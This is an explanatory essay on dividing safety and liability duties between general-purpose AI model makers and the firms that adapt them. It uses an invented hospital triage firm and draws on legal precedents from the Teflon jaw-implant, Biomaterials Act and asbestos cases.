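# Dividing safety duties between makers of general-purpose AI models and the companies that adapt them

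## What changes hands when a general model is adapted for a high-risk use

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data so that it can do many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. A small number of companies train such models, and thousands of others buy access to a finished one, or download it, and adapt it to a particular job. Some of those jobs are high-risk uses, in which errors can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. If a hospital buys an adapted model and a patient comes to harm, at least two companies helped make the product, and somebody has to decide which of them should have tested it, warned about it and monitored it, and which should pay for the damage. Courts and regulators have faced much the same question over plastics, asbestos, industrial chemicals and medical devices, and have not always answered it the same way.

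### The supply chain

The model maker trains a general-purpose model and supplies it to others. A specialiser adapts someone else's model for a particular use and supplies the result. The deployer uses the finished product in its own work, and the output affects another person, who usually has not chosen any of the suppliers. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same chain under slightly different labels. They call the specialiser the "deployer" and the hospital or bank that uses the product the "user".

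Real chains are often longer. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the language model. A second fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of data to change what it does), using data from two unrelated hospitals. The chain therefore has four contributors, plus the cloud company that rents out the computers.

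According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), model makers leave adaptation to others because they lack the capacity and the knowledge of each sector to do it themselves. In research the paper cites, fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for adapting OpenAI models rose from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. A maker may therefore have thousands of companies adapting its model, most of them much smaller than itself, and no practical way to track what each one does.

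### An invented triage firm

Suppose a twelve-person firm adapts a general-purpose model to rank emergency patients by urgency and sells the product to one city hospital. A nurse types a few lines about each arrival, the product suggests a place in the queue, and the nurse accepts or changes it.

The firm is invented, but researchers are already testing models at this job. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini pairs of clinical notes drawn from 228,104 children's emergency visits and asked it to pick the more urgent child. It was right 73% of the time, against 50% by chance, and was less accurate the closer the two children were in urgency. As *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* explains, ranking a patient too low can delay treatment of a life-threatening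 illness, while ranking a patient too high draws staff away from sicker people. Trained nurses also misclassify a substantial minority of cases, so one wrong ranking does not by itself prove that the product was defective.

### Four ways to adapt the model

The lightest way to adapt a model is to give it instructions. The triage firm writes a system prompt, a standing text that its software sends to the model with each nurse's note. The prompt can set out the urgency scale, the format of the answer and the cases that always go to the top. It cannot change everything about how the model behaves. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to follow a small set of rules that neither developers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. Several companies in the chain may also add instructions. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that if a model starts to treat one group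 of patients worse, an organisation may be unable to tell whether the cause is its own prompt, one that an earlier company added, or the two together.

The firm can also connect the model to documents and tools. Its software might look up the hospital's triage protocol and the patient's record and add the relevant passages to the prompt. Tools let the model act, for instance by paging a doctor. The firm chooses the sources and the permitted actions, and the maker receives only the passages the software sends. An outdated protocol would cause even a sound model to produce bad rankings.

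Fine-tuning through the maker's interface changes the model itself. The firm uploads examples, such as old notes labelled with the urgency level a senior doctor would have given, and the maker trains the model on its own computers and hosts the result. The usual technique adjusts only a small part of the model's parameters. Google Cloud suggests fine-tuning its Gemini models when instructions have not been enough and the customer has about 100 or more labelled examples. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the maker as contributing the base model and computing power, and the specialiser as contributing the data and expertise.

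The host can inspect both the training data and the tuned model's output. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which dates from the period of the GPT-4o models, describes how the company screens the training data, tests the tuned model in a simulated conversation, and refuses to release the model if it fails. Customers cannot change the thresholds. But the screening covers only violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, so a triage model that ranked a child with meningitis below a patient with a sprained ankle would pass.

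This route is also less available than it was. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from any customer after 6 January 2027. Google still offers self-serve fine-tuning.

Finally, if the maker has published a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output, the firm can download them. It can then run and retrain the model on any machines it chooses. It can also remove safeguards, which are training or filters meant to stop the model from producing harmful output. Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident too. Once the weights are downloaded, the maker can no longer monitor the model or recall it. Williams and colleagues note, however, that a specialiser with the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of its own changes than one working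 through an interface.

| Way of adapting | What the triage firm can change | What the maker can see | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The task and most defaults, but no hard rules | Prompts and answers, unless the customer has an exemption | The maker or the firm |
| Documents and tools | Also the sources and permitted actions | Only the passages that reach the model | The maker or the firm |
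| Fine-tuning through the maker's interface | Also part of the model's behaviour, within the maker's screening | Also the training examples and the tuned model | The maker or the firm |
| Fine-tuning downloaded weights | Everything, safeguards included | Nothing | The firm only |

The third column needs qualification because what a maker can see depends on the contract. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may contain prompts and answers for up to 30 days, to catch misuse. Approved customers can have their content left out of those logs, and they then become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. A hospital has good reason to want this for patient data. The drawback is that some dangers show up only across many interactions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives this as the reason for a new automated system that looks for such patterns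 and passes on only the type and severity of an alert. Where a firm rents another company's model through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft does not share the prompts and outputs with the model's maker.

Control over content filters can also pass to the adapting company. Microsoft filters requests to the OpenAI models it hosts and blocks those above a set severity, but customers can configure the settings. The triage firm may well want to loosen them, since emergency nurses routinely write about stabbings and overdoses.

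### What each side knows

Only the maker knows what went into the training data. If the triage firm tests the model on practice cases that were already in that data, a good score means very little. The maker also knows about failures it has found in its own tests or heard about from other customers. It may publish some of this. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it will be open about ways a model's behaviour departs from what the company intended, for example in the "system cards" that describe its models. Such disclosures concern the model in general, so the firm still has to work out what they mean for triage.

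The maker alone decides when to change or withdraw a model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews, with less if safety or compliance requires it. A fine-tuned model is withdrawn along with its base model. When Narang and colleagues published their results on GPT-5-mini in August 2026, OpenAI had already given notice in June that it would withdraw the August 2025 version of that model on 11 December. A hospital that relied on the 73% figure would need to test the replacement.

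The firm adapting the model, working with the hospital, knows the patients, the abbreviations in the notes, how long the queue gets on a Saturday night, and whether nurses still question the rankings or have begun to accept them without question. It can also test the model on local records. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the records of 39,375 patients at one university hospital in Thessaloniki. Results from elsewhere are a poor substitute. According to *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning*, agreement between models and human raters in earlier studies ranged from 0.125 to 0.899, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

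Neither side knows about some of the risks. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk may stay hidden from the organisation that finally uses the product. The supplier may keep quiet about it, probably for commercial reasons, or may never have noticed it, or the risk may arise only when the parts work together. In any case, companies see little of the supply chain beyond their own contract partners, a limit that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), following earlier work by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues, calls the "accountability horizon".

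Taking the product apart afterwards may not show whose contribution caused a behaviour. Hopkins and colleagues contrast Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined, with a blended soup. Different combinations of base model and fine-tuning data could have led to the same final behaviour, so the behaviour alone is not enough to identify the cause. This is probably the largest difference between an adapted model and an ordinary manufactured product, where an engineer can often pull out the broken part and read the maker's name on it. The problem is smaller with instructions and documents, which the firm can remove one at a time to see how the behaviour changes.

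### Duties that can be divided

"Responsibility for safety" covers at least seven jobs, and the same company doesn't have to do them all, so the phrase is too broad to be much use here.

When a firm adapts a general model to rank patients in a hospital's waiting room, the model's maker can test for faults that would affect any customer, but only the firm and the hospital can test how well the product ranks that hospital's patients. Documenting means recording how the product was built, what it is for and how it did in those tests. Warning means passing the relevant parts of that record to people who can act on them, such as telling a nurse that the product is unreliable for infants. Monitoring begins once the product is in use, when the hospital can see which patients got worse in the waiting room. The maker's logs, where they exist, do not normally show that. Correcting a fault may take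 a new prompt, which the firm can write in an afternoon, or a change to the base model, which only the maker can make unless it has released the weights. Reporting means telling an authority, and perhaps the other companies in the chain, that something went wrong, and someone must also compensate any patient who was harmed.

These jobs depend on one another, because the firm cannot warn about failures the maker has not disclosed, and the maker needs the hospital to report failures before it can correct them. Switching to another maker is not always easy, because makers that bundle their models with other tools can lock specialisers in (*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, 2025).

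### Negligence, strict liability and regulation in advance

The law has three main ways of making a company carry out a safety duty. Under negligence, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the harm. Under strict product liability, it pays if a defect in the product caused the harm, however careful the company was. Under advance regulation, an authority requires certain tests, documents or safeguards, and can fine a company that omits them or keep its product off the market before anyone is harmed.

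The American judge Learned Hand set out a test for reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge. Under this test, a company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L, or B < P × L. If the precaution would reduce the risk without removing it, B should be compared with the reduction in P × L.

In an invented example, the triage firm faces a 2% chance each year of a grave error costing €2 million if it does not test the model on local records. The test lowers that chance to 0.5%, which saves €30,000 a year in expected harm (1.5% of €2 million), and costs the firm €20,000. The firm would therefore be negligent to skip it. The maker would not be, because it would have to spend €150,000 to negotiate for the hospital's records and learn its abbreviations, which is more than the test would save.

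In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of giving a duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For an adapted model, this will seldom be the same company for every job, so each job has to be considered separately. For example, if the maker might replace the model without notice, the maker can prevent the problem by sending an email, while the company adapting it would have to keep retesting the model in case it had changed.

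Reed and colleagues propose something close to this. They would allocate responsibility by each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, but keep the organisation that uses the product as the main responsible party. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that recording a downstream company as the owner of the finished system does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control.

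Strict liability can also lead to the same precautions. If the firm has to pay for every defect, it will spend €20,000 on the test to avoid €30,000 in liability. If the maker has to pay, it can require the test in its contract or fund it, but with thousands of customers, it often won't know the test is needed.

Now suppose the triage firm has only €300,000 to lose. The test then saves it 1.5% of €300,000, or €4,500, so a firm that considered only its own finances would skip the test. Yet the firm can still prevent the harm most cheaply, and the patients still bear the full risk. Compulsory insurance would help, as would holding the maker liable alongside the firm. An authority could also require the test before the hospital switches the product on, but it would need to know which test to require.

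## Teflon in jaw implants: the liability of component suppliers

When a specialiser cannot pay for the harm its product causes, injured people look for a company further up the supply chain that can. American courts dealt with this in the 1990s. A company called Vitek had made jaw implants partly out of Teflon, the implants broke up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt. The patients sued DuPont, which had made the Teflon.

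### The Vitek implant

This history comes from *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit on about 280 of the patients' lawsuits. In the late 1960s Charles Homsy, who was researching prostheses at Methodist Hospital in Houston, invented Proplast, a spongy material that tissue could grow into. He founded Vitek in 1969 to make and sell it. Vitek mixed Teflon resin with carbons and solvents, then put the mixture through a patented eight-step process of heating, compressing and drying. For jaw-joint implants, it moulded the Proplast to shape and laminated one side with a clear Teflon film to protect the implant from wear where it met the lower jaw.

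DuPont made both the resin and the film. Other customers used the resin in aircraft bearings and frying pans, and the film in pipe insulation and solar collectors. Each implant sold for at least fifty dollars and contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's materials.

DuPont learned early what Homsy was doing, and on 13 March 1967 it wrote to the hospital that it did not make Teflon for medical use and had not run the long-term studies such use required. The letter also mentioned published reports that pure Teflon implants wore badly and tended to disintegrate in load-bearing joints. DuPont required the hospital to sign a disclaimer acknowledging these warnings and agreeing to rely on its own medical and legal judgment. The hospital signed a week later. Homsy replied that he knew the studies, that DuPont's references to them were "crucially incomplete", and that later research, including his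 own, had solved the problems. DuPont then filled the orders.

In 1977, after Congress had passed a new law on medical devices, DuPont had Homsy sign a policy statement as well. According to the statement, DuPont made Teflon for industrial purposes only, tested it only as far as ordinary users needed, and sold no surgical grade. Anyone who put it to medical use had to accept full responsibility for the consequences. (Model makers now put disclaimers of their own into their contracts.)

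For some years official opinion supported Homsy. Two advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, concluded that long-term clinical trials had established Proplast's safety and effectiveness, and the FDA authorised the jaw implant in 1983. By the late 1980s it was clear that the film was wearing into particles. DuPont stopped supplying Vitek in November 1989 because it feared lawsuits, and in January 1991 the FDA ordered the implants off the market.

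### The component parts doctrine

The appeals court upheld a judgment that DuPont had won without a trial. It relied on the component parts doctrine, under which the supplier of a sound part is generally not liable for a defective product that someone else designed with it. A year later the American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers whose summaries of the law many courts follow, included the doctrine in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under section 5, a component supplier is liable if the component is defective and the defect causes the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into the design of the product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. Giving technical advice about a component does not, by itself, count as substantial participation.

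The Eighth Circuit described similar exceptions. A supplier might be liable if its part was specially designed for one use, such as a replacement liner for a swimming pool, or if it had some control over the design of the finished product. DuPont had sold a general-purpose material and had no say in the implant's design.

The patients argued that the film's design, rather than a bad batch, made it defective for jaw implants, a use DuPont could foresee. The judges answered that a film with a different design would have been a different material. The mistake was Vitek's decision to use the film in jaw implants.

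The court held that whether DuPont could foresee the danger was irrelevant. A duty to act on such dangers would require DuPont to employ an expert in every customer's line of business and second-guess the customer whenever DuPont heard of a possible problem. The court considered this an intolerable burden, especially for a company that supplied a few cents' worth of material for the product. It quoted another judge's remark that there would be "no end to potential liability" for makers of nuts, bolts and screws. Vitek knew how it would use the film and was far better placed than DuPont to evaluate it for that purpose.

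For the same reasons, the court rejected the claim that DuPont should have warned the patients. It relied on an earlier case in which a worker had caught her hand in the chain of a machine for cleaning pig intestines. The chain's supplier had no duty to warn her, because the chain was safe in itself and the supplier had not helped to design the machine. The trial judge had also applied the bulk supplier rule, under which a company that sells material in bulk to a knowledgeable manufacturer meets its duty by making sure the manufacturer understands the risks. The appeals court did not need to decide that point, though reliance on an informed buyer would matter a good deal in asbestos litigation.

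Judge Heaney, dissenting, accepted the doctrine for suppliers who do not know how a customer's product might be dangerous. But Heaney pointed to evidence that DuPont knew Vitek was putting Teflon into jaws, and knew that Teflon could disintegrate in a load-bearing implant whatever its design. A chemist who had worked for DuPont for more than thirty years testified that all Teflon fragments severely under constant pressure from sharp edges. Holding DuPont responsible for what it already knew would not require any supplier to research its customers' trades. Heaney would have let a jury decide what DuPont knew, and whether it should have refused to sell the film for implants or at least warned Vitek adequately.

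The complaint that DuPont failed to warn Vitek seems weak, since DuPont had raised the studies in 1967 and Homsy had answered them. The argument that DuPont should have stopped selling Teflon to Vitek is harder to dismiss. It depends on whether DuPont knew that no design could work, at a time when the FDA's advisers thought Homsy's did. A jury could have decided that question either way, but none heard the evidence.

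The legal scholar David Fischer (2002), in *Product Liability*, defends the Teflon rulings with Calabresi's idea that the duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If courts had required DuPont to research Teflon's medical uses, it would have had a strong incentive to refuse all medical customers, including those with good products. Device companies can do the research instead and recover the cost from their own customers if the product is worth it.

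Fischer also separates finding a danger from guarding against it, because different companies may be best at each. In one case he discusses, *Beauchamp v. Russell*, a man tried to unjam a box-stacking machine that had been switched off, and air pressure left in the lines closed its plates on him. The air valve's maker sold it for many kinds of machine, but there was evidence that it could have written one set of warnings and installation instructions to suit every buyer. The court left a jury to decide whether it should have. A model maker is in much the same position when it finds a fault that would affect any customer.

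Splitting the work this way can waste money, as Fischer illustrates with an example from Richard Cunningham. Suppose a supplier can find a danger and warn of it for $23, the assembler can then fix it for $25, and the expected liability is $35. Each company does its part because that is cheaper than being liable, and together they spend $48 to avoid a $35 loss. If the expected liability is only $24, the supplier still spends its $23, but the assembler would rather pay for the accident than spend $25 preventing it. The total comes to $47, and nobody is any safer. So even if a model maker can test cheaply for some fault in triage, the test is worth its cost only if the specialiser will find it worthwhile to act on the result.

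### Why suppliers left the implant market

DuPont kept winning in court, but the doctrine that protected suppliers from damages did not spare them years of expensive litigation. The House Judiciary Committee's *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998), a report on a bill to protect suppliers, put the number of suits against DuPont at 651, in 41 states over ten years. The suits arose from sales of less than $100 worth of Teflon, and DuPont spent several million dollars defending them. Those figures came from DuPont's own lawyer, but the committee itself found no case in which a supplier of implant materials had lost a final judgment.

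Most of these companies had little reason to stay in the medical market. Makers of permanent implants used about 0.002% as much polyester yarn as all other buyers combined. In one study, every supplier questioned named legal risk as a prominent factor in deciding whether to sell to the medical market. The committee listed silicone, polyethylene and surgical stainless steel among the materials that suppliers had withdrawn or threatened to withdraw.

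Dissenting members of the committee doubted that there was a shortage. The 1997 register of medical devices still listed several manufacturers, and often many, for almost every implant said to be at risk. This does not quite settle the matter, because the bill's supporters warned that manufacturers would soon use up their stockpiles. The dissenters also objected that the bill would protect even a supplier that knew its material would injure or kill, as long as it delivered what the contract specified.

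The bill became law in August 1998 as the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. Under the Act, a company that supplies materials or parts for an implant is not liable for harm the implant causes, with three exceptions:

- It is the implant's manufacturer, which depends mainly on whether it registered with the health authorities as one, or should have.
- It sold the finished implant.
- It supplied material that did not meet the contract or the agreed or published specifications, and this caused the harm.

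A supplier may also be liable if it shares an owner with the implant's manufacturer or seller and that company cannot pay. The Act does not cover claims over the silicone in breast implants.

To limit the cost of litigation, the Act also lets a supplier ask for dismissal at the outset, and the judge decides from the written claims and sworn statements. Until the judge rules, the patient can generally demand the supplier's documents only on whether the material met its specifications. The patient must also sue the implant's manufacturer where that is possible.

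Within 90 days of a final judgment in the patient's case against the manufacturer, either side can ask the judge to bring a dismissed supplier back into the case. To do so, the judge must find, from the evidence in the record, that the supplier's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing caused the harm. If the patient asks, the judge must also find that the other defendants are unlikely to pay in full.

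This partly addresses the dissenters' fear that the law would protect suppliers that knew of a danger. But a patient would need a supplier's internal files to prove what it knew, and would have to build the trial record without them.

The Act did not bring suppliers back quickly. *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers*, a 1999 article in the trade journal Clinica, reported only a modest improvement. Campillo and Costello (November 2000) cited a case suggesting that implant manufacturers may invoke the Act on their suppliers' behalf.

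### Warning about a part that someone else adds

In the Supreme Court's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the defendants had made pumps, blowers and turbines for US Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos insulation or asbestos parts to work as intended, but the manufacturers often delivered it without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two veterans, Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries, developed cancer and sued. The asbestos makers were more obvious defendants, but they had gone bankrupt and, as in the Vitek litigation, could not pay. The plaintiffs apparently believed the Navy was immune.

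The justices held, by six votes to three, that a manufacturer has a duty to warn when its product requires the added part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. A product requires a part if the manufacturer tells the customer to add it, if the original part will need replacing with a similar one, or if the product would be useless without it. The majority agreed with the Eighth Circuit that foreseeability alone was too broad a test, and added that it would lead to users being given too many warnings. The majority limited the new rule to maritime law and left open whether the maker of the part might sometimes have to warn too.

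Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, thought only the asbestos makers had a duty to warn, and asked whether sellers of hot dog buns would now have to warn about processed meat. Both opinions cited Calabresi. The majority reasoned that a turbine maker knows what the finished combination will be, while a parts maker may not know where its part will be used. Gorsuch replied that manufacturers understand their own products best and have less incentive to warn when the duty is shared.

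In an AI supply chain, the company whose product requires someone else's part is usually the specialiser. Suppose the triage firm sells its software without a model, and the hospital connects one it already pays for. Because the software is useless without a model, a court that applied the reasoning in *DeVries* would require the firm to warn nurses about dangerous errors it knows such models make, even though it did not supply the model. The decision offers much less support for making the model maker warn about triage, because a general-purpose model works without triage software. The maker's position would change if it told customers to connect an outside tool that it knew made the model dangerous.

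### How far a model resembles Teflon

A general-purpose model has many safe uses, and its maker, like DuPont, could not learn every customer's trade. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) called such models "task agnostic" and listed as an open question how to divide liability among their providers, application developers and users.

But the doctrine protects only the supplier of a sound part, and soundness is harder to judge in a model. An engineer can measure a Teflon film against its specification, but nobody has an equivalent specification for everything a language model might write. If the model invents a symptom that is not in the nurse's note, it would probably invent facts in a law office too, which suggests a defect in the model. If it misreads one hospital's abbreviations, the mistake looks more like Vitek's, which was to choose a part without making sure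 it suited the job. Many errors will fall between these two cases. The argument that a different Teflon would not have been Teflon is also weak for models, because makers can retrain a model and keep selling it under the same name.

DuPont won even though it knew from 1967 onwards where its Teflon would end up, so a supplier's ignorance of the final use, which people sometimes cite to defend the doctrine, does not explain the result. The court was concerned about the cost of the expertise needed to act on that knowledge. A maker that hosts its model may know more than DuPont did, since prompts can explicitly show how the model is being used, although some customers' contracts keep prompts out of its logs. But it still lacks the medical knowledge to judge a triage product, and the majority's reasoning would excuse it from acquiring that knowledge.

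That reasoning is much less persuasive when a maker's own tests have found that the model underrates urgency in infants and the maker supplies it to a triage firm without saying so. Heaney's approach could make that maker liable. But a maker can avoid liability based on actual knowledge by running no such tests and keeping no logs. A court could ask instead what the maker should have known, but then it would have to decide how much medicine a software company ought to learn. Williams and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, in which the maker tests the model before release and gives specialisers clear operating limits. They add that even voluntary guidelines might help specialisers press makers for information about risks.

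DuPont's small share of the implant counted in its favour, though price was arguably a poor measure even then, since the few cents' worth of film was the surface that wore away. In the triage product, the model reads the note and produces the ranking, so it accounts for far more of the product's behaviour than a bolt does of a car's, but it is not necessarily the cause of every error. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which one company supplies the training data, a second trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. It concludes that each company's share of the blame is difficult to prove under existing law, and suggests borrowing from the US law on cleaning up polluted sites, under which each contributor is liable for its share and bears the burden of showing otherwise. This would help a patient who cannot inspect any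 of the systems, but it would be hard on a twelve-person firm that cannot inspect the base model either.

The comparison is weakest on control. In 1989 DuPont could refuse to sell Vitek more film, but it could do nothing about the film already in people's jaws. A maker that hosts its model can still correct it or switch it off. *Where Intention Goes* points out that product liability law traditionally looks for a defect that was present when the product left the manufacturer. An update to a hosted model could introduce a fault months after the hospital started using the product. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats an AI product as a stack of layers and would assign liability for a failure to whoever controls the layer that failed. Under that rule, the maker would be liable for a fault in a hosted base model for as long as it keeps the model running.

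Downloaded weights are much closer to Teflon, since the maker no longer controls them. If a specialiser then removes the safeguards, it seems fair for liability to move to the specialiser. *Where Intention Goes* would reduce the maker's liability even when the specialiser uses the model through the maker's interface. That is harder to accept, because a maker that hosts the model may be able to see the safeguards failing and step in.

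Makers can also lose the doctrine's protection by getting involved in a customer's product. Offering a standard fine-tuning service to any customer is probably not substantial participation, but sending engineers to help design the triage product might be. A federal court in Florida has let plaintiffs pursue a similar theory against Google. A maker that sold a version of its model built specially for emergency departments would resemble the pool liner's manufacturer more than DuPont.

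Beatriz Botero Arcila, a professor at Sciences Po Law School, takes the component cases as the starting point for *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*. It proposes that courts consider five factors:

- the relative expertise of the companies involved
- the stage of development at which safety measures would be most efficient
- the context in which the system is used
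- whether the supplier of an AI component should foresee particular uses and risks
- how far each company participated in the harmful outcome.

The fourth factor brings back foreseeability, which the Eighth Circuit had ruled out. Foreseeability makes more sense for a company that can watch its product in use than it did for a seller of plastic film. But the factors can conflict. In the triage case, expertise and context point to the firm and the hospital, while participation in the outcome may point to the model maker. Gorsuch's complaint in *DeVries* that multi-factor tests leave companies unsure of their duties would apply here too.

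A report that Mozilla (2025) commissioned from Botero Arcila recommends that companies along the AI supply chain share liability where someone can show fault, with stricter liability in some cases. It also recommends easing or shifting the burden of proof and giving claimants better access to evidence, because an injured person will rarely have the information to show fault. Congress did nearly the opposite in 1998, when it kept most of a supplier's files closed to patients so that the supplier would stay in the market.

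## Asbestos in pipe: relying on an expert buyer to pass on warnings

A company that sells asbestos can argue that its customer was an expert and should have warned everyone who handled the product afterwards. It can't argue, as DuPont could about Teflon, that the material was harmless until a customer like Vitek put it in a jaw, because asbestos itself is dangerous and the component parts doctrine protects only the supplier of a sound part. In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), the California Supreme Court set out when the expert-buyer defence works. The defence failed for Special Electric, even though its customer probably knew as much about asbestos as anyone in the United States.

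### Crocidolite for Johns-Manville

During the 1970s, Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the oldest and largest US manufacturer of asbestos products. A South African mining company shipped the mineral directly to Johns-Manville's factories. Special Electric took a commission and never possessed the asbestos.

Johns-Manville seemed to have little need for a broker's safety advice. It once had 30,000 employees. It had its own research department and ran one of the world's largest mines of chrysotile, the more common form of asbestos, in Quebec. It had known about the health hazards of asbestos since at least the 1930s and did not look to its suppliers for safety information. An epidemiologist who testified against Special Electric knew of no American company that understood asbestos better.

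The Johns-Manville factory in Long Beach made Transite, an asbestos cement pipe. The recipe did not call for crocidolite, a type of asbestos, but traces got in because the factory recycled broken bits of other products, which could make up as much as 20% of the mix. The pipe passed through a distributor to a supply company where William Webb worked as a warehouseman and truck driver. Between 1969 and 1979 Webb handled pipe that left a dusty residue and carried no warning label. In January 2011 he learned that he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by inhaling asbestos fibres.

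Webb and his wife sued. The jury found Special Electric liable for negligence and for failing to warn, but not for defective design. It put 49% of the fault on Johns-Manville, 18% on Special Electric and 33% on others. The trial judge overturned the verdict after Special Electric argued that it had no duty to warn such a sophisticated buyer. An appeals court disagreed with the judge, and the state Supreme Court upheld that decision.

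The jury's split shows that fault need not fall entirely on one company. More recent juries have divided it in a similar way. Gustavo Reyes Gonzalez, who cut engineered stone countertops for years, inhaled silica dust and needed a double lung transplant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury finds stone companies at fault in lawsuit by countertop cutter* (2024), the jury in his case held three stone suppliers 15%, 10% and 2.5% responsible. They therefore did not have to pay all of the $44 million or more that the jury set for noneconomic harms.

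### The sophisticated intermediary doctrine

In *Webb* the court formally adopted the sophisticated intermediary doctrine, under which a supplier may sometimes rely on an informed buyer to warn the people further down the chain. To use it, the supplier must prove two things:

- The buyer was informed. Either the supplier gave it adequate warnings, or the supplier knew that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
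- The supplier actually relied on the buyer to warn the people who would later encounter the product, and it was reasonable to do so.

The burden of proof matters a good deal here. Webb drove a truck for a company two sales removed from Johns-Manville and had no way of knowing what a broker had told the manufacturer thirty years earlier, whereas the broker could at least have kept the letters.

The court took three factors from the *Restatement* for deciding whether reliance was reasonable. One is the gravity of the risk, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. If a material is extremely dangerous, warning the buyer may not be enough, and the supplier may also need to ask how the buyer warns its own customers.

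Whether a supplier can rely on a buyer to pass on a warning also depends on how likely the buyer is to do so. The buyer's knowledge, reputation for care and incentives all matter here. For example, a buyer may keep quiet about an ingredient if a warning would put off its own customers. A supplier has more reason to trust a buyer that has its own legal duty to warn, as manufacturers in California do. But the supplier cannot ignore facts it knows that suggest the warnings will not be passed on.

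The last factor is whether the supplier could feasibly have warned users itself. A company that sells boxed goods can print a warning on the box, but one that delivers by tanker usually cannot identify the people who will use its customer's products.

Juries normally weigh these factors, so a supplier will seldom know in advance whether it has done enough. Metzger (2017), whose firm represents injured workers, welcomed this in *Toxic-tort litigation*, arguing that suppliers will find it "exceedingly difficult" to win without a trial because so many facts can be disputed. In a later case over engineered stone that did go to trial, the jury rejected the defence outright, according to Brayton Purcell, the law firm that announced the verdict.

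### Why Special Electric lost

Special Electric had arguably given up the defence before the appeal, because it never asked for a jury instruction on the doctrine and never tried to show that it had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. The court considered the defence anyway and found problems with every part of it.

The evidence conflicted on whether Special Electric had consistently warned Johns-Manville. Johns-Manville required every bag to carry a label warning that asbestos dust might cause serious bodily harm, but a supervisor at Long Beach recalled that bags of crocidolite did not have one until the early 1980s. The label also gave no information specific to crocidolite.

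Special Electric replied that Johns-Manville didn't need to be told. The court agreed that Johns-Manville knew about the risks of asbestos in general, but found no evidence that it knew how much worse crocidolite was. One expert at the trial said crocidolite was five times as dangerous as chrysotile, conceding it might be ten, and another said 500 times. Johns-Manville's long mining experience was with chrysotile. At least one Special Electric salesperson had also been telling customers that crocidolite was the safer kind, so a jury could reasonably doubt that Special Electric was counting on Johns-Manville to know it was more dangerous.

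The record also contained no evidence that Special Electric had actually relied on Johns-Manville to warn people like Webb. The court would have accepted indirect evidence, such as how the two companies usually dealt with each other, because direct proof is hard to find decades later. A former employee testified that Johns-Manville had failed to warn its own workers before the mid-1970s, which made it a poor choice for warning other companies' workers.

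### Whether a supplier may assume that its buyer knows

All seven judges agreed that Special Electric should lose, but, as the legal blog Appellate Strategist noted, they split five to two over when a supplier may rely on its buyer to pass on warnings. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye, joined by Justice Chin, objected to the words "should be aware". She thought a supplier should have to either warn its buyer or know that the buyer is already aware of the danger. Warning a direct customer costs almost nothing, because the supplier can put the warning in the offer, the contract or the packaging. And if the supplier may assume that its buyer knows, the buyer may assume the same of the next company, and so on down the chain, so that no one gives a warning.

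The majority reasoned from a 2008 case about a certified air-conditioning technician who was hurt by a gas that heated refrigerant gives off. The court held in that case that the manufacturer did not have to warn trained technicians about a danger they generally knew. The technician would have learned nothing new from a warning, and people who see too many warnings about obvious dangers stop reading them. The majority thought the same was true of an expert buyer. It called the exception narrow and expected that suppliers would still have to warn in most cases.

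The Chief Justice answered that technicians are a large class of people with the same training, whom the manufacturer never meets, while a supplier deals directly with its buyer and can warn it. This seems the better argument. *Webb* shows how easily someone could assume that Johns-Manville knew all about crocidolite, and one more sentence in a contract would not have made anyone pay less attention to warnings. The disagreement matters less than it might, because even under the majority's rule the buyer's knowledge must cover the specific danger.

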